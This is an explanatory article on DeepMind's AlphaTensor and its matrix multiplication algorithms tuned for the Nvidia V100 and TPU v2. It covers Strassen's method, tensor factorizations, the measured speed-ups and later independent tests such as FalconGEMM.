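# AlphaTensor's matrix multiplication algorithms for the Nvidia V100 and Google TPU v2

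## Fast matrix multiplication and the search for new algorithms

AlphaTensor is an artificial-intelligence system that searches for new ways to multiply matrices, the rectangular tables of numbers that neural networks and much scientific computing rely on. It was developed by DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google's parent company. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced it in *Nature*. Some of its algorithms need fewer multiplications than any previously known. DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for short measured running times, and the algorithms it found that way multiply large matrices faster than the standard routines on two chips, the Nvidia V100 and the Google TPU v2. DeepMind's headline figure was a speed-up of 10–20%.

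People often confuse the two with each other and with the theoretical question of how few operations matrix multiplication can require, which OpenAI settled in November 2026. Telling them apart requires some background on what the chips compute and how to compute it with less work.

### Matrices and the machines that multiply them

To multiply a matrix A by a matrix B, one takes a row of A and a column of B, multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. That gives one entry of the product. Take

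$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top-left entry of the product is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the other three are 22, 43 and 50. Computing all four takes eight multiplications and four additions. For two n × n matrices, the standard method needs n³ multiplications, because each of the n² entries needs n of them. Doubling n therefore requires eight times as many multiplications.

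Neural networks multiply matrices constantly because each layer computes weighted sums. The layer's weights form one matrix, and the data form another when the network processes many words or images at once. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs performs about 69 billion multiplications to process 4,096 words. The simpler steps between layers, such as setting negative numbers to zero, process each of the 17 million outputs roughly once. Matrix products therefore account for most of the arithmetic, so even a modest saving on them could matter.

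Most of this work runs on chips that do many calculations at the same time. A GPU (graphics processing unit) has thousands of small arithmetic units. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images, but the design also suits matrix multiplication very well because the entries of a matrix product don't depend on one another. Nvidia's V100, a GPU from 2017, also contains Tensor Cores, which multiply small low-precision matrices much faster than the general arithmetic units. Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) is a chip for neural networks with a large grid of multipliers at its centre. The second version, the TPU v2, also dates from 2017.

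An algorithm's speed depends on the software as well as the chip. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation on a GPU or TPU, and cuBLAS is Nvidia's library of tuned matrix routines, the standard that any new method on an Nvidia GPU has to beat. JAX is Google's system for writing numerical programs in Python. A compiler named XLA turns those programs into code for a given chip, often using fusion, which merges several operations into one pass over the data to avoid moving intermediate results to and from memory. Fawzi and colleagues turned AlphaTensor's algorithms into JAX code and compiled it before timing them, so the timings depend on the compiler as well as the mathematics.

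### Strassen's algorithm

In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed that two 2 × 2 matrices need only seven multiplications. His method first adds and subtracts entries within each matrix and then multiplies the sums. With the same A and B as above, and with a₁₂ standing for the entry in row 1 and column 2 of A, the seven products are:

| Product | Formula | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
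| m₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| m₂ | (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁ | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| m₃ | a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂) | 1 × (−2) = −2 |
| m₄ | a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| m₅ | (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂ | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| m₆ | (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂) | 2 × 11 = 22 |
| m₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | (−2) × 15 = −30 |

Only additions and subtractions remain:

- top left: m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇ = 65 + 8 − 24 − 30 = 19
- top right: m₃ + m₅ = −2 + 24 = 22
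- bottom left: m₂ + m₄ = 35 + 8 = 43
- bottom right: m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆ = 65 − 35 − 2 + 22 = 50

These answers are correct, but the method used 18 additions and subtractions where the standard one used four. The extra operations are not worthwhile for single numbers.

Trading a multiplication for extra additions becomes worthwhile when the entries are themselves matrices. Strassen's formulas still hold when large matrices are divided into 2 × 2 grids of square blocks and the blocks take the place of numbers. The order of multiplication matters for matrices, but every product above keeps its A part on the left and its B part on the right. If each block is 2,048 × 2,048, multiplying two blocks in the standard way takes about 8.6 billion multiplications and nearly as many additions, while adding two blocks takes about 4.2 million additions. One block product therefore takes about as many operations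 as 4,000 block additions, and Strassen's algorithm saves one block product by using only 14 more block additions than the standard method. The gain is smaller on real chips, because additions also require moving data to and from memory.

Each of the seven block products is itself a matrix multiplication, so the same method can be applied again. Applying it twice splits each matrix into a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and takes 7 × 7 = 49 block products, compared with 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for standard multiplication. Fawzi and colleagues call this two-level version Strassen-square, and it is the main human-designed algorithm they compare with AlphaTensor's in their chip tests.

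### Writing an algorithm as a factorization

Searching for methods like Strassen's by machine requires a uniform way to write them down, which starts with a table that represents matrix multiplication itself. For 2 × 2 matrices, the entries of A, B and the product C are each numbered from 1 to 4, row by row, and the table is a cube of 4 × 4 × 4 cells, with one axis for each matrix. A cell contains a 1 if the product of its A entry and its B entry is a term in its C entry, and a 0 otherwise. Since c₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₃, the cells (a₁, b₁, c₁) and (a₂, b₃, c₁) both contain a 1. Eight of the 64 cells contain a 1, one for each multiplication in the standard method. Such a cube of numbers is a tensor, and the one for n × n matrices is written 𝒯ₙ.

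A single product in a Strassen-like method corresponds to three lists of coefficients, u, v and w. The list u tells which entries of A to add together, v does the same for B, and w tells where the resulting product goes and with what sign. For m₂ above, u = (0, 0, 1, 1), v = (1, 0, 0, 0) and w = (0, 0, 1, −1). Multiplying the three lists together, so that cell (i, j, k) gets the value uᵢvⱼwₖ, gives a very simple tensor, which mathematicians call a rank-one term. A factorization is a set of R such terms that add up to the target:

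$$\mathcal{T}_n=\sum_{r=1}^{R} u^{(r)}\otimes v^{(r)}\otimes w^{(r)}.$$

R, the rank of the factorization, is the number of products that the algorithm uses. It is seven for Strassen's.

The term for m₂ fills four cells. One of them, (a₃, b₁, c₃), belongs in the answer, since a₂₁b₁₁ is part of the bottom-left entry. The other three don't belong, and the terms for m₁, m₄ and m₆ cancel them. This cancellation must be exact, so an approximate factorization isn't valid. The target tensor doesn't depend on the numbers in A and B, so if the terms add up to it in every cell, the algorithm's formula for each output is the row-by-column formula rearranged, and it is correct for any A and B. Checking this for a 4 × 4 grid means comparing 4,096 cells. The guarantee holds only in exact arithmetic, whereas chips round their numbers, and the effect of rounding differs between algorithms.

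A factorization is easy to check, but finding the smallest one for a tensor is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves the problem efficiently in every case. When Fawzi and colleagues wrote, the smallest number of products needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices was still unknown, although Laderman had found a method in 1976 that uses 23. Earlier computer searches had often adjusted the coefficients continuously, which tends to produce factorizations that are only approximately correct. DeepMind avoided this problem by allowing only a fixed set of whole-number coefficients, for example −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. As a result, the search will miss any good algorithm that needs other coefficients.

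### TensorGame

DeepMind's idea was to treat the search as a game for one player, TensorGame. It runs as follows.

1. The game starts from the tensor of the multiplication in question, say 𝒯₄ for a 4 × 4 grid.
2. At each move the player writes down three lists u, v and w, which amounts to choosing one product.
3. The game subtracts that rank-one term from the tensor. What is left is the part that the algorithm doesn't yet account for.
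4. Every move earns a reward of −1.
5. The game ends when every cell holds zero. The moves then form a valid factorization, and the total score is minus the number of products.

A player using Strassen's algorithm would clear the 2 × 2 tensor in seven moves and score −7, compared with −8 for the standard method. A player who reaches the move limit takes a further penalty, based on an estimate of how many more products the remaining tensor could need. For the chip experiments, DeepMind added a reward based on runtime at the end of the game without changing the rules.

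The game is hard because it has so many possible moves. Most interesting cases offer more than 10¹² at every turn, compared with a few hundred in chess or Go. AlphaTensor is a descendant of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for those board games, and it chooses moves in a similar way. A neural network takes the current tensor as input, suggests a sample of promising moves, and estimates the scores that the game could still reach. A tree search then plays out many possible continuations. It favours moves that have led to good estimates or that the network rates highly, with a bonus for those it has seldom tried. After enough of these trials, AlphaTensor makes one of the moves that came out best, and the search begins again from the new tensor. Finished games are used to train the network further. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaTensor evaluates a position by the top quarter of the predicted scores rather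 than their average, because a single excellent game is enough.

DeepMind trained AlphaTensor on the games it played and on 5 million random factorizations, each paired with the tensor it produces. These pairs were easy to generate because adding up terms to make a tensor is trivial, even though breaking a tensor into terms is hard. Training on both worked substantially better than training on either alone. DeepMind also rewrote the target tensor in around 100,000 equivalent forms and let AlphaTensor play in all of them, since a solution in any form converts back into an ordinary algorithm with the same number of products. Training took about a week on Google's TPUs.

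### Products, exponents and seconds

"Faster matrix multiplication" can mean using fewer multiplications for small matrices, having the number of operations grow more slowly as matrices get larger, or taking less time on a chip. An improvement in one does not necessarily improve the others.

AlphaTensor's best-known record is a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices with 47 products, two fewer than Strassen-square and the first improvement for this case in 50 years that Fawzi and colleagues knew of. But the algorithm works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. Even numbers count as zero there, so a set of products can miss the target tensor by 2 in some cell and still be correct, while in real-number arithmetic that 2 is an error. A factorization in whole numbers that is correct for real numbers, however, is also correct modulo 2. The chip tests used real-number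 arithmetic, so the record of 47 does not apply to them. For real numbers, AlphaTensor only matched Strassen's 49 products for 4 × 4 matrices, but it improved on other sizes, such as a 4 × 5 matrix times a 5 × 5 one, where it used 76 products instead of 80.

The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest power of n that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n increases without limit. Standard multiplication gives 3. Strassen's algorithm, applied recursively, gives about 2.81, because doubling n multiplies the work by seven instead of eight. Later methods lowered the exponent to about 2.371, though Fawzi and colleagues point out that such methods are useful only for matrices of astronomical size. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof didn't construct an algorithm, and *What the Machine Invented*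 (2026), a study of OpenAI's October results, notes that it yields "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) then constructed a fixed block method in Strassen's style that, applied recursively, gives an exponent as close to 9/4 as one likes.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released *The matrix multiplication exponent is nine fourths*, which proves that no algorithm can achieve an exponent below 9/4. This matches the earlier upper bound, so the exponent is exactly 9/4. Many researchers had expected 2, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In Maier's description, the proof supposes that some algorithm beats 9/4 and uses it to repeatedly shrink certain networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. The networks would eventually become smaller than the minimum size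 set by a separate theorem. The proof has also been written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that a fresh rebuild of the Lean version passed two independent checking programs.

The theorem concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed as matrices grow without limit, and Maier says explicitly that it would not change practical computing. It is also of little use for small matrices. OpenAI's paper includes a bound for fixed sizes, which the Lean version omits. Under this bound, any method for multiplying n × n matrices needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For n = 4, the minimum is 12, far below the 49 that the best real-number methods in DeepMind's paper used.

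If block additions took no time and each block product took as long as before, an algorithm with 49 products instead of 64 would cut the running time by 23%, a speed-up of 31%. Additions do take time, so the actual gain should be smaller. Its size depends on the chip and the compiler, and it can differ between two algorithms that both use 49 products, since one may need more additions or have additions that XLA can fuse more easily. Before AlphaTensor, Strassen-square was the only known factorization of the 4 × 4 tensor with 49 products. AlphaTensor found more than 14,000 others in standard arithmetic, none of which can be turned into another by reshuffling. The algorithms that DeepMind timed on the V100 and the TPU v2 have the same 49 products as Strassen-square, so any advantage over it had to come from the rest of the computation.

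## DeepMind's measurements on the V100 and TPU v2

In the original TensorGame, every algorithm with 49 products scores −49, however long it takes to run. To find fast algorithms, DeepMind timed candidates on the target chip during training and included the measured runtime in the score.

### The runtime reward

The reward for move t became

$$r'_t=r_t+\lambda b_t.$$

Here r is the old reward of −1 per move, b is a reward for speed, and λ sets how much speed counts. The speed reward is zero until the end of a game, and only a game that ends in a correct factorization earns it. In the main text of the *Nature* paper, Fawzi and colleagues describe b as minus the algorithm's measured running time. The formula in their supplement is slightly different, because it compares that time with Strassen-square's:

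$$b=\frac{T_{\text{Strassen-square}}}{T_{\text{found}}}-0.8,\qquad \lambda=5.$$

A shorter time earns a larger reward under either description. With the second formula, an algorithm as fast as Strassen-square earns 5 × (1 − 0.8) = 1 point, and one that is 4% faster earns 1.2. Each extra product still subtracts a whole point. An algorithm with 50 products would have to run 20% faster than Strassen-square to match its total reward, so the speed reward mostly served to pick out the fastest algorithms with 49 products. Fawzi and colleagues think the speed reward might be enough on its own in theory, but they found that keeping the penalty for each product helped learning.

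DeepMind left λ at zero for most of the training, since early algorithms use many products and are slow anyway. It also added the full list of earlier moves to the neural network's input, because the running time depends on all the products chosen so far, and the tensor left over in the middle of a game determines only what the algorithm still has to compute. Timing every line of play in the tree search would have taken too long, so the search used the network's own predictions of the speed reward, and DeepMind timed only the algorithms from finished games on a real chip.

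During the week-long general search, DeepMind trained the network on 64 TPU v3 cores while 1,600 actors, copies of AlphaTensor playing the game, ran on TPU v4 chips. Fawzi and colleagues don't separately report the computing resources used for the runtime search, which needed extra hardware because each actor had its own timing server and sometimes used others.

### Timing a candidate

DeepMind did all the tuning in the main experiment on one problem, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices. Each matrix splits into a 4 × 4 grid of 2,048 × 2,048 blocks. DeepMind applied each algorithm only once and left the 49 block products to the chip's standard routine, which is already very efficient at that size.

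The V100 changes its clock frequency as it runs, which makes precise timing difficult. When Fawzi and colleagues used a simple method to time one algorithm 1,000 times on each of 100 GPUs, its estimated advantage over Strassen-square ranged from 4% to 11.6%. That spread is larger than most of the differences they wanted to measure. They reduced it by timing the candidate and Strassen-square one after the other, when the clock frequency was likely to be similar, and recording the ratio. They did this four times and took the median. Each timing covered six multiplications in a row, each using the result of the one before, so that the GPU couldn't run them in parallel. They timed the most promising algorithms on as many as 17 servers.

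For the published figures, DeepMind timed the winning algorithms again, this time against standard multiplication, with the V100's clock fixed at its maximum of 1,530 MHz. Each figure is the median of 200 runs, with a standard deviation below 0.4 percentage points. As a check, the team repeatedly estimated Strassen-square's speed-up on the V100 and got values between 4.15% and 4.3%.

The timings exclude moving the matrices to and from the GPU's memory, which any method has to do. They also exclude splitting the matrices into blocks and joining the blocks of the result, which standard multiplication doesn't need. Fawzi and colleagues argue that a program in CUDA, Nvidia's lower-level programming system, could read the blocks straight from the full matrix, so that this step would take almost no time. That is reasonable, but they timed JAX code on matrices already split into blocks. Running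 the same code on an ordinary matrix would take additional time for the splitting.

On the V100, DeepMind used float32, a 32-bit number format with about seven significant digits. On the TPU it used bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits that is more common among TPU users. Fawzi and colleagues don't mention the V100's Tensor Cores, but these accept only 16-bit inputs, so float32 products normally run on the general arithmetic units. The V100 figures are therefore for a much slower mode than the one Nvidia designed for neural networks. In 16-bit arithmetic, Tensor Cores would speed up the block products far more than the additions, so the additions would cancel more of the time saved by using fewer products.

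### Speed-ups at seven sizes

DeepMind's benchmark code divides the running time of the comparison method by that of the new algorithm. The speed-up is this ratio minus one:

$$s=\frac{T_{\text{standard}}}{T_{\text{algorithm}}}-1.$$

A speed-up of s reduces the running time by s/(1 + s), which is always less than s. At the highest speed-up in the main results, 23.9%, a task that took 100 seconds takes about 81 seconds, a saving of 19.3%.

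The table gives the speed-ups that Fawzi and colleagues report over standard multiplication, which on the V100 is cuBLAS. The two "gain" columns, derived from these figures, compare AlphaTensor's algorithm with Strassen-square. For example, the gain at size 8,192 on the V100 is 1.085/1.043 − 1 = 4.0%.

| Matrix size | V100: Strassen-square | V100: AlphaTensor | V100: gain | TPU v2: Strassen-square | TPU v2: AlphaTensor | TPU v2: gain |
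|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 4.3% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 6.6% | 10.3% | 3.5% |
| 10,240 | 6.8% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| 12,288 | 10.1% | 13.3% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 13.9% | 4.6% |
| 14,336 | 16.1% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| 16,384 | 13.8% | 16.6% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 11.2% | 3.7% |
| 18,432 | 15.3% | 17.9% | 2.3% | 6.9% | 12.3% | 5.1% |
| 20,480 | 21.3% | 23.9% | 2.1% | 8.4% | 13.9% | 5.1% |

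DeepMind's announcement, *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022), gives a headline speed-up of 10–20%. This refers to the AlphaTensor columns, where twelve of the fourteen figures are within that range. Much of the speed-up was already available from Strassen's 1969 method. AlphaTensor's gain over Strassen-square is about 2–4% on the V100 and 3–5% on the TPU.

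On the V100, the speed-up over standard multiplication nearly triples between the smallest and the largest size, while the gain over Strassen-square falls by almost half, so the growth with size comes from Strassen's idea. The work in the block products grows with the cube of the matrix size and the work in the additions only with its square, so the additions become a smaller share of the total. However, both algorithms had larger speed-ups at 14,336 than at 16,384, probably because cuBLAS handles some sizes better than others.

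If the chip performs each block product as efficiently as the full multiplication, the 49 block products take 49/64, or 76.6%, of the standard running time. The rest of each algorithm's running time is overhead, mostly additions. At size 8,192 on the V100, the overhead is 19.3% of the standard time for Strassen-square and 15.6% for AlphaTensor's algorithm. At 20,480, the largest size, it is 5.9% and 4.1%. AlphaTensor's algorithm therefore has about a fifth less overhead than Strassen-square at 8,192 and about 30% less at 20,480, where there was little overhead to remove.

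On the TPU, the same calculation gives Strassen-square an overhead of 17.2% at the smallest size and 15.7% at the largest, although the additions should matter much less at the largest size. The TPU may perform block products less efficiently than one large product, which would violate the calculation's assumption. Fawzi and colleagues don't discuss the difference between the chips.

The matrix size used for tuning also affected the speed-up. In a further TPU experiment, Fawzi and colleagues trained AlphaTensor on matrices of size 16,384. The resulting algorithm had a speed-up of 13.5% at that size, compared with 11.2% for the original algorithm tuned at 8,192, and it reached 15.8% at 20,480. Below 16,384 it was slightly slower than the original, with a speed-up of 9.0% compared with 10.3% at 8,192. At the two largest sizes it was almost 7% faster than Strassen-square, the biggest gain over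 that method on either chip.

### Why more additions took less time

AlphaTensor's tuned algorithms need more additions than Strassen-square but run faster. Strassen-square, written as a flat list of 49 products, has 432 non-zero coefficients spread over 114 sums: 49 of A blocks, 49 of B blocks and 16 for the blocks of the result. A sum of k blocks takes k − 1 additions (none if the "sum" is a single block), so the algorithm needs 432 − 114 = 318 block additions. Fawzi and colleagues report that the 49-product algorithms AlphaTensor found without a speed reward have between 455 and 636 non-zero coefficients, which means 341 to 522 additions. They give no such count for the tuned algorithms.

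The number of additions is a poor guide to how long they take because chips add numbers faster than they can fetch them from memory. Suppose a program adds four blocks in three separate steps. Each step reads two blocks and writes one, so the program moves nine blocks. If the compiler fuses the steps into one pass, the program reads four blocks and writes one, a total of five. Adding only three blocks in two separate steps moves six, so the fused sum moves less data even though it has one more addition.

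XLA can also combine an addition with a multiplication. Matrix routines on GPUs can add a product to an existing block while writing the result, which saves a separate pass over the data. XLA fuses only some operations, depending on how they follow one another. Fawzi and colleagues attribute their result to XLA's ability to group the additions in AlphaTensor's algorithms more efficiently, even though those algorithms contain more additions. AlphaTensor had no information about the compiler or the chip, so it could find such algorithms only through the timings.

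The explanation is plausible, and the extra additions rule out the simplest alternative, that AlphaTensor found a method with less arithmetic. But the team did not report a run with fusion switched off or a measurement of memory traffic, either of which would have tested the explanation directly.

DeepMind also ran each algorithm on the other chip. At size 8,192, the algorithm tuned on the V100 had a speed-up of 8.5% on the V100 but only 2.8% on the TPU. The one tuned on the TPU had a speed-up of 10.3% on the TPU and 4.4% on the V100. Fawzi and colleagues take this as evidence that tailoring an algorithm to its hardware is important, though the support is indirect. The comparison with Strassen-square is stronger evidence, because AlphaTensor's advantage over it disappeared when the algorithms were swapped. Strassen-square had a speed-up of 6.6% on the TPU, more than twice that of the V100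 algorithm, and 4.3% on the V100, about the same as the TPU algorithm. The test can't separate the effect of the chip from that of the compiler, since XLA produces different code for each chip, and the number format changed too.

### How far the measurements reach

Random variation can't explain AlphaTensor's lead over Strassen-square. The smallest gap between them in the table is 2.6 percentage points, several times the standard deviation. Picking the fastest of many noisy timings usually exaggerates the winner's speed, but DeepMind timed the winning algorithms again under stricter conditions. The algorithms also kept their lead at six larger matrix sizes that DeepMind hadn't used for tuning.

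The choice of baseline is more open to question. DeepMind's pseudocode builds Strassen-square from a flat list of 49 products, the same way it builds AlphaTensor's algorithms. Programmers can instead apply Strassen's method in two nested steps, which reuses many of the sums and takes 198 block additions instead of 318. The nested version may not be faster, since AlphaTensor's own algorithms show that fewer additions don't always mean less time, but Fawzi and colleagues report no timing for it. They also cite earlier hand-tuned versions of Strassen's algorithm for CPUs and GPUs but don't include any in the comparison.

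Brown (2022) raised a similar doubt the day after publication, on a mailing list for BLIS, a library of matrix routines. He recalled that an implementation of Strassen's algorithm based on BLIS had gained more than 10% on CPUs for square matrices, whereas DeepMind's gained 7–9% on the TPU. He couldn't tell whether the chip or the implementation was responsible for the smaller gain. If it was the implementation, a better implementation of Strassen-square might have matched AlphaTensor's algorithms, which were only a few per cent faster.

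Brown also noticed that DeepMind seemed to have tested only square matrices, while the earlier CPU work had included other shapes. Neural networks often multiply a large matrix by a long, thin one, which changes the balance between products and additions. The seven sizes tested are all multiples of 2,048, so they divide evenly into a 4 × 4 grid, and the smallest is 8,192. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs that processes 4,096 words needs a product only half as large in each dimension. The V100 speed-ups shrink quickly as the matrices get smaller, so there may be little or nothing to gain at 4,096.

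The accuracy of the tuned algorithms is another gap. Fast algorithms can magnify rounding errors, by an amount that depends partly on their stability factor, for which lower is better. Strassen-square has a stability factor of 144. Fawzi and colleagues report values from 136 to 1,046 for the 49-product algorithms that AlphaTensor found without a speed reward, so some are slightly better than Strassen-square and others much worse. They give no value for the tuned algorithms, even though rounding matters most in coarse formats such as the TPU's bfloat16.

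Fawzi and colleagues treat writing low-level code by hand as a separate problem from finding new algorithms, and they believe experts could make AlphaTensor's algorithms even faster. They are probably right, since custom CUDA code often outperforms what JAX compiles, as they acknowledge. But experts could speed up Strassen-square too. AlphaTensor's algorithms were faster than Strassen-square under XLA partly because they suited the way XLA fuses operations, and that advantage could shrink or vanish when a programmer chooses which operations to fuse.

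## What later tests and implementations found

Strassen's algorithm had already run faster than cuBLAS on the V100 four years before AlphaTensor. Huang, Yu and van de Geijn (2018) wrote their own kernels for it, described in *Implementing Strassen's Algorithm with CUTLASS on NVIDIA Volta GPUs*. They used 32-bit arithmetic, as DeepMind later did on the V100. One level of Strassen gave a speed-up of up to 11%, and two levels gave 19% at size 20,480. At that size, DeepMind measured 21.3% for Strassen-square and 23.9% for AlphaTensor's algorithm.

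The two implementations can't be ranked from these figures, because cuBLAS had probably changed between the two sets of tests and DeepMind didn't time the splitting of matrices into blocks. But the figures give no reason to think that hand-written code would have beaten DeepMind's on the largest matrices. The hand-written code's clearest advantage was on smaller matrices. Huang and colleagues' one-level version became faster than cuBLAS at size 1,536 and their two-level version at 7,680, whereas the best earlier GPU code did so only at 7,168 and 13,312, respectively.

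Programs for Strassen's algorithm usually add the blocks, store each sum in memory and then call a standard routine to multiply the sums. Huang and colleagues merged these steps. A GPU multiplies large matrices in small tiles, which it copies from main memory into faster memory on the chip. Their kernel reads matching tiles from two blocks and adds them as it copies them. When a product is finished, the kernel adds it directly to the one or two blocks of the result that include it. It never stores a sum as a complete matrix, so the one-level version needs no extra memory. On a V100 with 16 GB, it could multiply matrices of size 36,000, while the older one-level code ran out of memory after 22,500.

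The same technique worked less well for two levels. Each sum can then contain four blocks, and Huang and colleagues estimated that the kernel might need 1,900 GB of data per second, about twice what the V100's memory can deliver. Their two-level code therefore stores the sums for the outer level and merges only those for the inner level. *Strassen's Algorithm Reloaded on GPUs* (Huang, Yu and van de Geijn, 2020), the journal version of this work, reports the same headline speed-ups.

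### Tests of DeepMind's published factorizations

D'Alberto, an engineer at AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs, ran the first of the later tests. *Strassen's Matrix Multiplication Algorithm Is Still Faster* (2023) describes chaining together factorizations from DeepMind's public collection. One chain, made up of a 3 × 3 step and two 2 × 2 steps, splits each matrix into a 12 × 12 grid and needs 23 × 7 × 7 = 1,127 block products instead of 1,728. That saves 35%, compared with 23% for Strassen-square, but the blocks are much smaller and the chain needs many more additions.

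D'Alberto ran these algorithms in 64-bit arithmetic on a 16-core AMD processor and a Radeon VII, an AMD graphics card. On a single processor core, one or two levels of Strassen beat the standard routine from a size of about 2,500, while the deeper chains never matched it. Results on the graphics card were similar. With all 16 cores in use, no fast algorithm beat the standard routine at any size. D'Alberto attributes this to slow additions and to block products that had become too small to run efficiently.

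He didn't test DeepMind's chip results, although his title sounds like a rebuttal of them. He selected algorithms by grid size and number of products and doesn't mention the ones that DeepMind tuned for the V100 and the TPU. He also ran additions and multiplications as separate library calls, which rules out the fusion to which Fawzi and colleagues attributed their advantage over Strassen-square. He found that splitting matrices more finely to save more products isn't worthwhile with ordinary library calls on the machines he used.

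Zhu, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *FalconGEMM*. FalconGEMM is a program that generates fast matrix multiplication code for different chips. It takes its coefficients from DeepMind's published code, for grids with two to five blocks along each side. For every matrix shape, it estimates which algorithm will be fastest, and it uses standard multiplication if none of them is likely to be faster.

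Zhu and colleagues took 24 sizes of weight matrix from the layers of three AI models: the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and the video generator HunyuanVideo. They combined each with 40 sizes of input, from 512 to 20,480 rows, to make the 960 test shapes. They compared FalconGEMM with the best standard library on each of two Nvidia GPUs and three CPUs. The last column leaves out the shapes for which FalconGEMM fell back on standard multiplication.

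| Device and number format | Average gain, all shapes | Average gain, fast algorithms only |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20, 8-bit | 7.6% | 11.2% |
| Nvidia H20, bfloat16 | 7.5% | 11.1% |
| Nvidia A100, 32-bit | 11.8% | 17.0% |
| AMD CPU, 32-bit | 12.2% | 12.6% |
| ARM CPU, 32-bit | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Intel CPU, 32-bit | 12.9% | 14.3% |

Zhu and colleagues also timed DeepMind's own JAX implementation. Its calculated speed exceeded the hardware's nominal peak on a few very large matrix shapes, which is possible because Zhu and colleagues counted all the operations in standard multiplication for every method, including those that a fast algorithm skips. On small shapes, it was often slower than the standard routines. FalconGEMM was 12% to 56% faster than DeepMind's code on average, depending on the device. If these results are in the same order as the library comparisons, DeepMind's code was about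 level with cuBLAS on the A100 and roughly 11% slower on the H20.

Both programs draw on AlphaTensor's factorizations, but some of the gap between them comes from FalconGEMM's freedom to avoid fast algorithms where they are slower than standard multiplication, rather than from better programming. A cleaner test of the programming used Strassen's algorithm throughout, on the H20. A straightforward version beat cuBLAS by 5.3% on average. Merging steps to reduce memory traffic and rescheduling the work raised this to 7.8%, so these changes accounted for about a third of the final gain.

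In an analysis of simulated workloads on the H20, Zhu and colleagues report that FalconGEMM gained about 11% by selecting among algorithms instead of always using Strassen's. DeepMind's collection includes both new algorithms and old ones that AlphaTensor rediscovered, and Zhu and colleagues don't report a run without the new ones, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from AlphaTensor's discoveries. They also didn't repeat DeepMind's original experiment, since none of the five devices was a V100 or a TPU.

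FalconGEMM also sped up whole models. In the stage where a model processes its prompt, the average gain over PyTorch, a widely used system for running neural networks, was 18.1% on the A100 in 32-bit arithmetic. On the H20 it was 12.2% in bfloat16 and 11.5% in 8-bit arithmetic. The H20 gains are larger than those in the table partly because a model's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next, so FalconGEMM can add up the weight blocks in advance. For a 4 × 4 grid with 49 products, however, storing these sums takes about three times as much memory as the original weights, which would be a serious problem for the largest models.

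Six of the thirteen authors work for Tencent, the Chinese technology company that developed HunyuanVideo, and two work for Nvidia. They were testing their own software, so they may have chosen tests that favored it. But the Nvidia employees had little reason to make cuBLAS look slow, since Nvidia makes it.

### When the saving outweighs the memory traffic

FalconGEMM decides whether to use a fast algorithm by comparing the arithmetic it saves with the data it has to move. Suppose that the algorithm splits A into an m × k grid and B into a k × n grid and uses R block products, each of which takes p arithmetic operations. Let a, b and c be the number of entries in one block of A, of B and of the result. The chip performs F arithmetic operations per second on the products, and its memory moves β matrix entries per second. If arithmetic limits the products and memory limits the additions, the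 fast algorithm wins when

$$\frac{(mkn-R)\,p}{(mk+R)\,a+(kn+R)\,b+(mn+R)\,c}>\frac{F}{\beta}.$$

The numerator is the number of operations saved, and the denominator is the number of entries that the additions move. The program reads A once and writes R sums, each the size of one block, then does the same for B. To form the result, it reads R products and writes the finished matrix.

For square matrices of size N, a 4 × 4 grid and 49 products, the condition shrinks to N/26 > F/β. Huang and colleagues give the V100's peak speeds as 15.67 trillion operations per second in 32-bit arithmetic and 125 trillion on the Tensor Cores, with 900 GB per second from memory. An entry takes four bytes in 32-bit arithmetic and two in 16-bit. At size 8,192, the calculation gives:

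| | 32-bit arithmetic | 16-bit, Tensor Cores |
|---|---|---|
| F/β | 70 | 278 |
| Break-even size | about 1,800 | about 7,200 |
| Standard multiplication | 70.2 ms | 8.80 ms |
| 49 block products | 53.7 ms | 6.73 ms |
| Additions | 3.6 ms | 1.82 ms |
| Fast algorithm, total | 57.4 ms | 8.55 ms |
| Speed-up | 22% | 3% |

Tensor Cores make the products eight times as fast, but halving the size of each entry makes the additions only twice as fast, so nearly all of the saving disappears. FalconGEMM recovers some of it by combining the products while they are still on the chip, which removes the R from the last bracket of the inequality. With that change, the ideal speed-ups would be 24% and 9%.

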